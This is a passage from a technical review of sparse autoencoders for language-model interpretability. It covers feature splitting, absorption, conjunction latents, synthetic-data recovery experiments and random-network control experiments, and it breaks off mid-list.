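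A dictionary between these extremes can keep both the number of atoms and the number of active latents fairly small. The first section's example has 60 yes-or-no variables, about 30 of them true at a time, and an SAE with an L0 of 10. If we divide the variables into ten groups of six, each group has 64 combinations, so 640 atoms can represent every combination within every group. The SAE can then reconstruct all 60 variables perfectly with one active latent per group, which matches its L0.

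A sparse and accurate fit therefore does not show that the network's code is sparse. In this example the code is as dense as before, and the dictionary achieves a sparse fit by adding atoms. The grouping is also arbitrary. If the variables are independent and equally strong, all of the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to divide 60 variables into ten groups of six give the same loss. Two training runs could therefore return quite different latents, even though each latent has a precise meaning in terms of the variables.

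This strategy has limits, since 20 yes-or-no variables already have about a million combinations. But the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had enough latents for every combination of 25 such variables. Real text contains only some of these combinations, so the same number of latents could cover more than 25 variables.

### Artefacts and genuine conjunctions

Bussmann and colleagues illustrate conjunction latents with colours and shapes. Even if a network represents "red" and "triangle" independently, an SAE can use fewer active latents by learning a single latent for "red triangle". *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the same incentive and treats the result as a failure to find the basic features. That is correct if the network's code is additive, because the network then has separate directions for red and triangle, and their combination is an artefact of the SAE. But if the code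 is conjunctive, "red triangle" may accurately describe what the network stores.

Storing combinations can help a network represent how things are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) explain in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector can represent a scene with both animals, but not which one is sitting on the other. To represent that, the network also needs a way to bind each animal to its role.

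One proposal multiplies the two vectors to be bound. Let x be a sum of features vᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and y a sum of features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Their outer product is the table of every entry of x times every entry of y. A linear map π then compresses the table to the size of the layer, which gives

r = Σ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

The sum runs over all pairs of features, and each pair has its own direction. A thousand features produce up to a million directions. If x and y each have five active features, 25 pairs are active at once. A dictionary with one atom per pair would describe this code correctly, because the network adds up directions for pairs. But it would not show that a thousand features generate the million directions, and no latent would stand for "red" alone. A later layer could still detect red by adding up the activity of every pair that includes it.

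The atoms can help to distinguish an additive code from an outer-product code. In an additive code with perpendicular directions of equal length, "red triangle" and "red circle" share the red direction, so their atoms have a cosine of 0.5. In an outer-product code, the two atoms are perpendicular, at least before compression. The interaction vector gives a more exact comparison. If "blue" and "circle" represent the absence of "red" and "triangle", this vector is zero for the additive code and nonzero for the outer-product code. Bussmann and colleagues use high cosine similarity between atoms as a sign of composition. This works for additive codes but could miss composed atoms in an outer-product code, where atoms that share a factor don't overlap.

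Published dictionaries contain latents that fit either explanation. Wattenberg and Viégas describe an earlier SAE catalogue that had no single latent for English prepositions, but had separate ones for prepositions in scientific or statistical text and prepositions in discussions of poetry. The network might combine prepositions with contexts non-additively, or it might only add the two, with the SAE then combining them into one latent. We cannot tell which from the latents' names. A dictionary can also miss combinations that the network represents. "Inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for an SAE to learn, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

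A dictionary can hide shared concepts even without conjunctions. Suppose a layer stores x + Ay, where x describes the current word, y describes the previous word, and the matrix A maps y to new directions. If x and y are both sparse, this is a sparse additive code, and a good dictionary would find two atoms for each feature, v and Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Each atom is correct, but the dictionary doesn't record that "the current word is toxic" and "the previous word is toxic" involve the same concept. If a single matrix related many such pairs, researchers could use it to organise the dictionary.

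Wattenberg and Viégas present all of this as conjecture about idealised networks. They report mostly negative results from a search for this kind of binding in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and some positive signs in recurrent networks. The outer product shows that a correct conjunction latent is possible, but it does not show that language models have many of them.

### Splitting

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a general one. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a "punctuation mark" latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Suppose the network represents a comma by adding a direction for punctuation to a perpendicular direction for commas, and does the same for every other mark. Each time a mark appears, the L1 penalty is 2 with separate latents for the two directions and 1.414 with one latent that combines them,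 which is 29 percent less no matter how rare the mark is.

Unlike a conjunction of independent properties, which requires extra atoms, merging the general property of punctuation into the atoms for its specific kinds saves one, because the dictionary no longer needs an atom for punctuation in general. This works because every punctuation mark belongs to exactly one kind, so the general property never occurs alone. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain splitting by treating concepts as sets of data points. In those terms, splitting replaces the original set with nearly disjoint subsets, and few latents need to fire on any one point.

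*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports a different kind of splitting. An SAE trained on part of GPT-2 Small split a binary attribute, which of two names came first in a sentence, across ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small, mostly separate set of sentences with no clear shared meaning. Overfitting does not fully explain this, because retraining with other random seeds or data produced latents more alike than chance would predict.

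They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 100 dimensions. Half of the points came from a Gaussian centred at μ and half from one centred at −μ, both with variance 1 in every dimension. Each centre was at distance 2 from the origin. One latent per cluster seems the natural description, and an SAE with only two latents learned roughly this solution when λ was between 1 and 3.

Makelov and colleagues then built an SAE with 1,000 latents without training it. They drew 1,000 random points from the same distribution and used their directions for both the encoder and the atoms. A negative constant kept each latent inactive unless an input lay far enough along its direction. They adjusted the encoder's scale for each λ and compared this SAE with the best one that had two latents, one per cluster. The random dictionary had the lower total loss for values of λ up to about 7, beyond which the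 best two-latent SAE hardly fired. Since the atoms were random draws, more training data would not remove the advantage. When they trained SAEs with many latents, these also learned to use many of them.

The scatter causes this. Giving a latent a small activation lowers the total loss if the input extends more than λ/2 along the latent's atom. A typical input extends only about 1 along a random atom, but the largest of 1,000 such values is usually above 3, so for λ up to about 6 there is nearly always some latent that lowers the loss when activated. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 100 comes from the scatter. Both ideal atoms lie on the line through the two centres, which accounts for only 5 of the 104, so the two ideal latents leave at least 95 percent of the squared length in the residual.

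The 1,000 latents therefore outperform the two ideal atoms mainly by reconstructing the scatter, which consists of 100 independent Gaussian variables that are active on every input and, as the previous section found, have no recoverable axes. Without the scatter, the two ideal atoms would point at the only two activations, and no dictionary could do better. The result shows that a two-valued feature can be split across many latents when its background is dense. Makelov and colleagues note that this splitting need not mean that an SAE has failed, since the best sparse description may not include a yes-or-no attribute.

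### Absorption

Feature absorption leaves the general latent in the dictionary but makes it unreliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption*. In one of their examples, a latent fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. They also proved that the training objective favours this arrangement.

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short". Both have length 1, they are perpendicular, and f₂ never occurs without f₁. The proof considers a family of SAEs in which a number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of absorption:

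- The general latent has encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and atom f₁.
- The specific latent has encoder direction f₂ and atom f₂ + δf₁.

For a word such as "snake", the activation is f₁. The general latent equals 1, the specific latent equals 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. For "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The general latent is now 1 − δ, because the encoder subtracts δ when f₂ is present, and the specific latent is 1. The reconstruction is

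(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is exact for every δ. If the two features occur together with probability p₁₁ and f₁ occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the average L1 penalty is p₁₀ + (2 − δ)p₁₁. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent does not activate on "short".

The specific atom in this construction has length √(1 + δ²), greater than 1, so the calculation overstates the saving for SAEs that fix the length of their atoms. The table gives both versions of the calculation.

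| For an input with both features | δ = 0 | δ = ½ | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Specific latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 penalty | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| L1 penalty with atoms of length 1 | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 |

The conclusion still holds after the correction, and it becomes stronger. Full absorption gives each of the two activations that occur an atom in its own direction, so no dictionary of any size can reconstruct them exactly at a lower penalty. The original proof compares only SAEs within the δ family.

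Absorption requires a hierarchy and some pressure towards sparsity. It can occur without dense features and without superposition, since the two directions here are perpendicular. It also doesn't require a spare atom, because the specific feature never occurs alone, which leaves only two activations to reconstruct. Every value of δ gives perfect reconstruction, so even a tiny sparsity penalty is enough to determine which value training favours.

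Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, with λ set to 0.00003. One feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and each of the others on 5 percent. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, still on 5 percent of inputs, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. They also found absorption in toy SAEs that used a version of TopK without an L1 penalty.

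In practice, features vary in strength and hierarchies have exceptions. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature, its latent fell to 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1, and to zero when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, and the general latent fell only to 0.67. The latent values of 0.22 and 0.67 correspond to a δ of about 0.78 and 0.33, so absorption weakens under these conditions but does not vanish. A test that counts only latents that fall to zero would miss these partial cases.

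Tang and colleagues offer another explanation, which does not rely on a sparsity penalty. In their example, one latent responds to four breeds of dog. They prove that if an encoder can produce this pattern, an encoder can also produce one in which at least one breed, such as the border collie, has its own latent and the original latent responds only to the other three. Training can stall at such patterns, so the trained SAE might end up with one.

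A better optimiser should reduce absorption if absorption is a place where training stalls, but should find more of it if absorption lowers the loss, as in the proof by Chanin and colleagues. Tang and colleagues show only that training can stall at absorbed patterns, not that it is more likely to stall there than at other patterns. In their model, "dog" also has no direction apart from those of the breeds, so the model leaves out the case in which a specific latent takes over a general feature's direction. The loss-based explanation is more convincing for that case.

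### Changing the objective

If the objective causes these distortions, a different objective might prevent them. Bussmann and colleagues train Matryoshka SAEs, which have ordered latents and a loss that adds up several reconstruction errors. The first error comes from reconstructing the input with only a small initial group of latents, the next with a larger group that contains the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so training favors early latents that represent general properties.

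The "short" example shows how this counters absorption. Suppose the first group includes the general latent but not the specific one. If the general latent stays active on "short", the first reconstruction misses only f₂, and its squared error is 1. If the general latent is silent, the reconstruction misses both directions and the error is 2. Full absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction loss on each such input. With atoms of length 1, it reduces the L1 penalty by at most 0.586λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

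Bussmann and colleagues report less absorption and atoms that are less similar to one another, but slightly worse reconstruction. Martin-Linares and Ling caution that latents in these SAEs can still be redundant or composite.

The new objective can recover a shared feature only if the network gives it a shared direction. In an additive code, a single "red" atom helps reconstruct every red object. In an outer-product code with perpendicular, equally common pairs, an atom that averages all the red pairs reduces the squared error no more than an atom for red triangles alone. The nested errors then do not favor learning "red", even if later layers use it.

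## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Training may not produce the lowest-loss dictionaries identified in the previous section. To find out what it does produce, researchers choose a set of feature directions, generate artificial activations from them, train an SAE and compare its atoms with the chosen directions.

### Features present half of the time

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) ran a nearly minimal test in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Each input in effect combines one of two colours with one of two shapes. All four combinations are equally common, so each feature is present on half of the inputs. They trained a toy network to pass the four features through a two-dimensional layer, then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on that layer.

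The network put the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. It used superposition even though the features were dense, which surprised Anders and colleagues. The arrangement works because no input has two colours or two shapes.

Suppose red is (1, 0), blue is (−1, 0), triangle is (0, 1) and circle is (0, −1), so that a red triangle is (1, 1). At every learning rate and penalty strength that Anders and colleagues tried, the SAEs with the lowest loss learned atoms along the four diagonals, one for each combination of colour and shape. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found true features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with the diagonals.

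Both sets of four atoms can reconstruct any activation (a, b) exactly. The L1 penalty is |a| + |b| with the true atoms, and 1.414 times the larger of |a| and |b| with the diagonals. For a red triangle at (1, 1), the diagonals reduce the penalty by as much as the conjunction latent in the previous section. When the two strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1.00 with the true atoms and 0.94 with the diagonals. Anders and colleagues found that SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently with independent strengths, which the penalty does not explain. They also tried penalising similarity between atoms, but this could not help because the diagonals are exactly as far apart as the true directions.

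In a further test, three quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. SAEs then found the true features more often, but still not reliably. If the network kept the same layout and strengths were uniformly distributed, the average penalty would be 0.63 with the true atoms and 0.77 with the diagonals. The objective now favoured the true atoms, so the remaining failures probably came from training that got stuck at a worse solution.

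### The wrong number of active latents

At almost the same density, an SAE in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) perfectly recovered all five feature directions. The features were perpendicular, in a 20-dimensional space, and one was positively correlated with the other four. Each was present on 40 percent of inputs, so two were active on average. The SAE had five latents and an L0 of 2. It used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others and the L0 can be a fraction.

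Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, but training moved the SAE away from it. The atoms for the other four features each picked up some of the direction of the feature they were correlated with. When they made the correlations negative, the four atoms picked up a negative amount of that direction instead.

For example, suppose feature A is present on half of the inputs that contain feature B, and the SAE has room only for B's latent. If B's atom leaves A out, the squared error from A is 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, or 0.5 on average. If B's atom includes half of A's direction, the error is 0.25 whether or not A is present, which halves the average. The SAE's constant vector can supply A's overall average, so B's atom only has to add the difference between A's average when B is present and its overall average. That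 difference is positive for positively correlated features, negative for negatively correlated ones, and zero for independent ones.

The larger version of the experiment had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations among them. The features' densities fell steadily from 34.5 percent to 5 percent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, although these densities add up to about 9.9. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

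They also built an SAE from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained, mixed SAE. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the trained SAEs.

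Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The latents were most useful for detecting known properties of text at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The later discussion of tests covers the decoder projection score they propose for choosing the L0.

### Why similar densities gave opposite results

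Features were present on 50 percent of inputs in one experiment and 40 percent in the other, so density can hardly explain why one failed and the other succeeded. Geometry explains more, because all four atoms in the plane of colours and shapes can rotate by 45 degrees and still reconstruct every input with at most two latents. The L1 penalty is lower when the atoms lie along the diagonals. For a TopK SAE with k = 2, the loss would be the same in both orientations.

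With five perpendicular features and five latents, the SAE can reconstruct every input using an average of two latents only if its atoms match the features. Each feature sometimes occurs alone, and if no atom pointed in its direction, the SAE would need extra latents for those inputs. BatchTopK also has no L1 penalty, which could favor an inexact code with a smaller L1 norm.

Both successes depended on information that is unavailable in practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the total number of features and how many were active, and they had more dimensions than features. Cui and colleagues tested SAEs on data in superposition and found that they generally failed to recover every feature unless the features were extremely sparse. Dense additive codes are recoverable in some cases, but the evidence covers only small codes without superposition.

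### Too few latents

A dictionary that is too small causes the same kind of mixing as an L0 that is too low. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the extreme case of an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The more common feature was present on 25 percent of inputs. When the other feature occurred independently on 20 percent of inputs, the latent learned the common feature exactly, and the constant vector contained the other feature at its average strength, 0.2.

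They then let the rarer feature occur only alongside the common one, on a fifth of those inputs. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the rarer feature's direction as of the common one's. This is close to 0.24, the best ratio for an SAE that uses the same direction to encode and decode, with no constant and no penalty. Compared with using the common feature's direction alone, that ratio reduces the squared error on inputs with the common feature from 0.20 to 0.15.

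A stronger L1 penalty did not help here, because including the rarer feature does not make the latent fire more often. It did help when the features were positively correlated but each could occur alone, because a mixed latent then fires more often. It made no difference for negatively correlated features. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with a weak penalty.

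To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues took trained SAEs, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's atom should lose that part. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. The movement was largest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose atom lost the most of the new atom's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use when linking to style sheets and other files.

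Hedging also limits the Matryoshka SAEs from the previous section, because each inner group of latents is a very small dictionary. Training to reduce the inner reconstruction errors tends to add parts of the specific features to a general latent, while absorption tends to subtract them. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, Chanin and colleagues multiplied the inner error by 0.25 and the two effects almost cancelled. When the three specific features had different densities, no single multiplier balanced the effects for all three.

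### Sparse data with poor recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAEs can fail to recover a sparse additive code. A bad dictionary therefore does not establish that a network's code is dense or non-additive. The synthetic data used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the data.

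In one version of the data, every feature had the same density, 0.625 percent. SAEs of three common designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features from the same data.

In the other version, densities ranged from about 0.0003 percent to 6.3 percent, closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest TopK does better because its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. Tang and colleagues' benchmark,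 described earlier, showed a similar gap between TopK and an L1 penalty.

Each input activates only 20 of the 3,200 features, but all the features share 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about 0.45 to the readout along any other direction. On a typical input, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would have readouts above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 active ones. Even an encoder given every true direction would therefore select mostly wrong latents. TopK's near-perfect score means that it found the right atoms, but the score does not measure whether they were active on the right inputs.

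The scale of the data's axes can matter as much as the training method. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) generated data by adding two of 16 random directions in eight dimensions, then stretched it by up to a factor of 100 along some axes. SAEs trained on the stretched data had an average cosine of 0.50 with the true directions, though unrelated random directions might score nearly as high in so few dimensions. Undoing the stretch before training raised the average to 0.84, although the two versions contain the same information. The difference arises because SAEs are trained on squared error, which counts a mistake along the most stretched axis 10,000 times as much as a mistake of the same size, before stretching, along the least stretched one.

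The layers of a real network stretch activations in this way, but removing the stretch does not always help. When Xiao and Wilson generated the sparse features directly in the output coordinates, removing the stretch lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.48. To decide whether to remove it, a researcher would have to know in which coordinates the network's code is sparse.

### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a generator that resembles a language model more closely while keeping the code additive. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only when its more general one does. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than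 the model has features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested each SAE latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes that they trained on the true feature labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Raising the L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their feature but also fire more often when it was absent.

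They conclude that the bottleneck is the SAE and its training, and that researchers should not blame failures on a false assumption of linear features. The small dictionary makes hedging inevitable, but the shortfall comes largely from what the objective rewards, because a dictionary of 4,096 correct latents does exist and the probes show that a simple linear detector could fire them accurately. The experiment shows that failures like those in language models can occur even when features are linear, though it cannot show that language models' features are linear.

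The table compares the share of features active at once with the outcome. For the 3,200-feature experiment it uses the version with equal densities.

| Experiment | Features and dimensions | Average share active | Latents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders and colleagues | 4 in 2 | 50% | 4 | Combinations instead of features |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, small | 5 in 20 | 40% | 5 | All recovered at the true L0 |
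| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, large | 50 in 100 | 22% | 50 | All recovered at the true L0 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 in 100 | 0.6% | 3,200 | 99.9% with TopK, 0.1% with BatchTopK |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, benchmark | 16,384 in 768 | 0.2% | 4,096 | Best F1 about 0.88 |

Poor recovery is therefore weak evidence of a dense code. Crowding, dictionary size, L0 and training method all affected recovery, and the features were fairly dense in the two experiments where a standard SAE with the correct settings recovered all of them.

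Known features also let researchers check the scores they use on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same generator and compared their benchmark scores with how well their atoms matched the true directions. Sparse probing, which measures how accurately a few latents can detect a property, tracked the true match fairly well, but it saturated early. With 16 latents, accuracy at detecting single features was above 99 percent for almost every SAE, while the average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

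The spurious correlation removal benchmark did worse. It trains a probe on two properties that occur together, then measures how well deleting latents stops the probe from relying on the unwanted property. At the usual setting of ten deleted latents, an SAE with perfect latents scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted latents, SAEs that matched the true directions better tended to score lower.

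### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time rather than in a single pass, which avoids some of the interference between overlapping features. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested a matching pursuit SAE and other SAEs on 20 features. Eleven were general, and the other nine were specific cases of three of the general ones. Features overlapped within each level but were perpendicular across levels. Standard SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but gave related specific features a negative overlap that the true directions did not have. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered both the overlap within levels and the separation between them, and it too did worse when the overlap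 within a level became large.

On the benchmark with 16,384 features, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but poor features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features were more crowded, and matching pursuit explained more of the variance while its atoms matched the true features less well. This is probably because in a crowded space some atom always lies near the part of the input not yet explained, so each step can reduce the error whether or not that atom's feature is present. This is compatible with the result on 20 features, because so few features leave few such accidental matches. Together, the results suggest that a better search for sparse codes can make a dictionary worse when it is trained only to reconstruct its input.

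### The missing test of a conjunctive code

In every experiment so far, the activations are sums of the features' contributions. Chanin's audit includes properties such as "features 17 and 1,098 are both active", but only as labels for the probes to predict. A literature search found no experiment that trains an SAE on a code in which known variables appear in every combination and have known non-additive effects. *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024) covers the reverse case, in which a sparse autoencoder trained on images develops mixed selectivity in its own units.

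The nearest work changes the SAE. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but let the decoder add a vector for each pair of active latents, in proportion to the product of their activations:

x̂ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ

A similar term covers triples. With atoms (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) for the first section's conjunctive code, an ordinary decoder would reconstruct "both" as (1, 1, 2), when the true average is (1, 1, 0). A pair vector equal to the interaction vector, (0, 0, −2), corrects the error exactly. PolySAE can therefore represent this code with one latent per property, while an ordinary SAE needs a third atom for the combination.

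Koromilas and colleagues ran their main tests on four language models, where the true interactions are unknown. When a single latent had to detect a known property, average F1 rose by about 8 points out of 100. The strength of the pair terms had almost no correlation with how often the two latents fired together (r = 0.06), so the terms reflect more than co-occurrence. In one example, latents for stars and for coffee interacted on the word "Starbucks".

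But the pair and triple terms did not generally improve reconstruction. Squared error was higher than for the matching ordinary SAE in seven of 12 comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. If non-additive effects made up much of the residual, a decoder that could represent them should usually have reduced it. This is weak evidence that they did not, because in practice the pair terms had to share only about 64 directions.

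A direct test could start with six independent yes-or-no variables, aᵢ, and generate activations as

x = Σ aᵢvᵢ + γ Σ aᵢaⱼwᵢⱼ

Each variable has a direction vᵢ, and each of the 15 pairs has a direction wᵢⱼ that appears only when both variables are true. If all 21 directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the interaction vector for a pair is exactly γwᵢⱼ. Setting γ to zero gives an additive control with the same variables. The experimenter could vary γ, the density of the variables and the L0, and train dictionaries with 6 atoms (enough for one per variable), 21 atoms (one per variable and one per pair) and 63 atoms (one per nonempty combination of variables).

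The most informative comparison would be between conjunction latents at γ = 0, where they can only be artefacts, and at larger γ, where the code contains pairs. A pair's direction never appears without the directions of its two variables, so by the absorption argument, its atom should be close to vᵢ + vⱼ + γwᵢⱼ, which reduces to the artefact vᵢ + vⱼ at γ = 0. The two kinds of latent could fire on exactly the same inputs and receive the same label, and only the wᵢⱼ part of the atom would distinguish them. A harder version of the experiment would pass random weighted sums of the six variables through a ReLU, as in many models of cortex. This can create all 57 possible interactions at once, and their directions need not be perpendicular.

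## Control experiments with random data, networks and dictionaries

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers cannot check a learned dictionary against them as they can with synthetic data. They can instead remove some of the structure in the data, network or dictionary, repeat the analysis, and see whether the scores fall. If a score stays the same, it does not depend on what they removed. If it falls, it depends on something they removed, but not necessarily on sparsity, because each control removes several things at once.

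| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data instead of activations | All structure in the activations | The number of dimensions |
| Random weights in the network | Everything the network learned | The text and the network's architecture |
| Random atoms in the dictionary | The learned directions | The trained network, and an encoder that can still learn |

### Gaussian data

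*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with SAEs trained on random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension, 768. In both cases the reconstruction error fell roughly as a power of the number of latents. The exponent was about −0.26 for the activations and −0.04 for the Gaussian data. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by about 16 percent on the activations but by less than 3 percent on the Gaussian data. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents in the first case and 34 million times as many in the second. (These figures leave out a constant error term, which a later section covers.)

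The error must eventually fall on any data as the dictionary grows because, according to the paper, an infinitely wide dictionary could have an atom in every direction. Only the rate at which it falls is informative, and the difference in rates shows that GPT-2's activations are not a structureless cloud that fills all 768 dimensions evenly.

The activations could differ from such a cloud without being sparse. They might, for example, vary mainly along fewer dimensions. An SAE with n latents, k of them active, can choose among roughly nᵏ sets of atoms, ignoring constant factors, and each set spans k dimensions. In a Gaussian cloud with d dimensions, the chance that a point lies within a small distance ε of one such span is proportional to ε^(d−k). For a typical point to have some span that close, nᵏ × ε^(d−k) must be about 1, so for very wide dictionaries the squared error can fall no faster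 than

ε² ≈ n^(−2k/(d−k))

The Gaussian experiment used k = 32, which limits the exponent to −0.087 in 768 dimensions. The trained SAEs achieved about half of that. If the data filled only 278 dimensions, the limit would be −0.26, the same as the exponent for GPT-2. So Gaussian data with no features could, in principle, produce a curve as steep as GPT-2's.

Dense variables with only a few possible values could produce it too. In the earlier example with 60 yes-or-no variables, half of them true at a time, 640 atoms were enough to reduce the error to zero. The paper suggests that activations contain a spectrum of components with different amounts of structure, with Gaussian noise at one extreme. That is a reasonable reading of the exponents, but the structured components could be dense as well as sparse.

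A control that shares more properties with the data is more informative. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several datasets with Gaussian data of the same mean and variance. On synthetic data built from sparse features, SAEs needed much less latent activity than on the Gaussian control to explain the same share of the variance. The advantage over the control was smaller on 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors. By this measure the word vectors are less clearly sparse than the synthetic data, although the comparison used a single random seed.

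### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they also randomised the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network, and in another they kept the trained embeddings. A third version used the model's weights from before training.

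The researchers trained a TopK SAE with k = 32 on each network and sampled 100 latents from it. A language model wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it. Using only the description, it then judged whether marked tokens in other passages activated the latent. In the largest model they tested, descriptions of latents from the random networks worked about as well as those from the trained network. In the smallest model, descriptions from the random networks scored lower.

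One reading is that an SAE can produce interpretable latents from dense mixtures. In a layer with random weights, each neuron applies a nonlinearity to a random combination of all the layer's inputs, much as in models of nonlinear mixed selectivity. Heap and colleagues found some support for this reading in a toy experiment that passed sparse and Gaussian data through a small random network. SAEs could describe the two sets of outputs with almost equal sparsity, although the inputs had differed a great deal. A random network can therefore make its output look sparse even when its input contains no sparse variables.

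The other reading is that the latents are correct, because the text is already sparse. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. If the input is x = Dz with a sparse z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

If data has a sparse code in a dictionary D, multiplying it by a weight matrix W keeps the same code but replaces the atoms with the columns of WD. A transformer also adds each layer's output to its input, so the token's vector remains present throughout the network. An SAE trained on a random transformer could therefore recover token identity, which is a real and very sparse feature of the activations.

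The latents' behaviour favours this second explanation. In random networks they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The SAEs had 64 latents per dimension, which gave the largest model about 262,000, several times the size of its vocabulary. The smallest model had about 33,000, too few for one latent per token, which may partly explain why its random versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

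They also ran a control in which the trained network received fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time. Descriptions then worked about as well as chance. This confirms that the scoring procedure does not give a high score to every latent, but it does not help to choose between the readings, because activations almost unrelated to the text cannot have good textual descriptions, whether they are sparse or dense.

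Token identity alone can produce a good average score on this test, so such a score from a trained network is not evidence about how the network encodes what it has learned.

### Properties that a network has to compute

A random network should do worse on a test of something that no single token reveals. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, built such a test from board games. They used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. Both networks received only lists of moves. A move such as "Nf3" shows that a knight has gone to f3, but whether it is still there depends on later moves, which a network has to track.

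Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and compared the latents with properties such as "there is a knight on f3". They used two scores:

- **Coverage** takes the latent that best detects each property and averages these latents' F1 scores.
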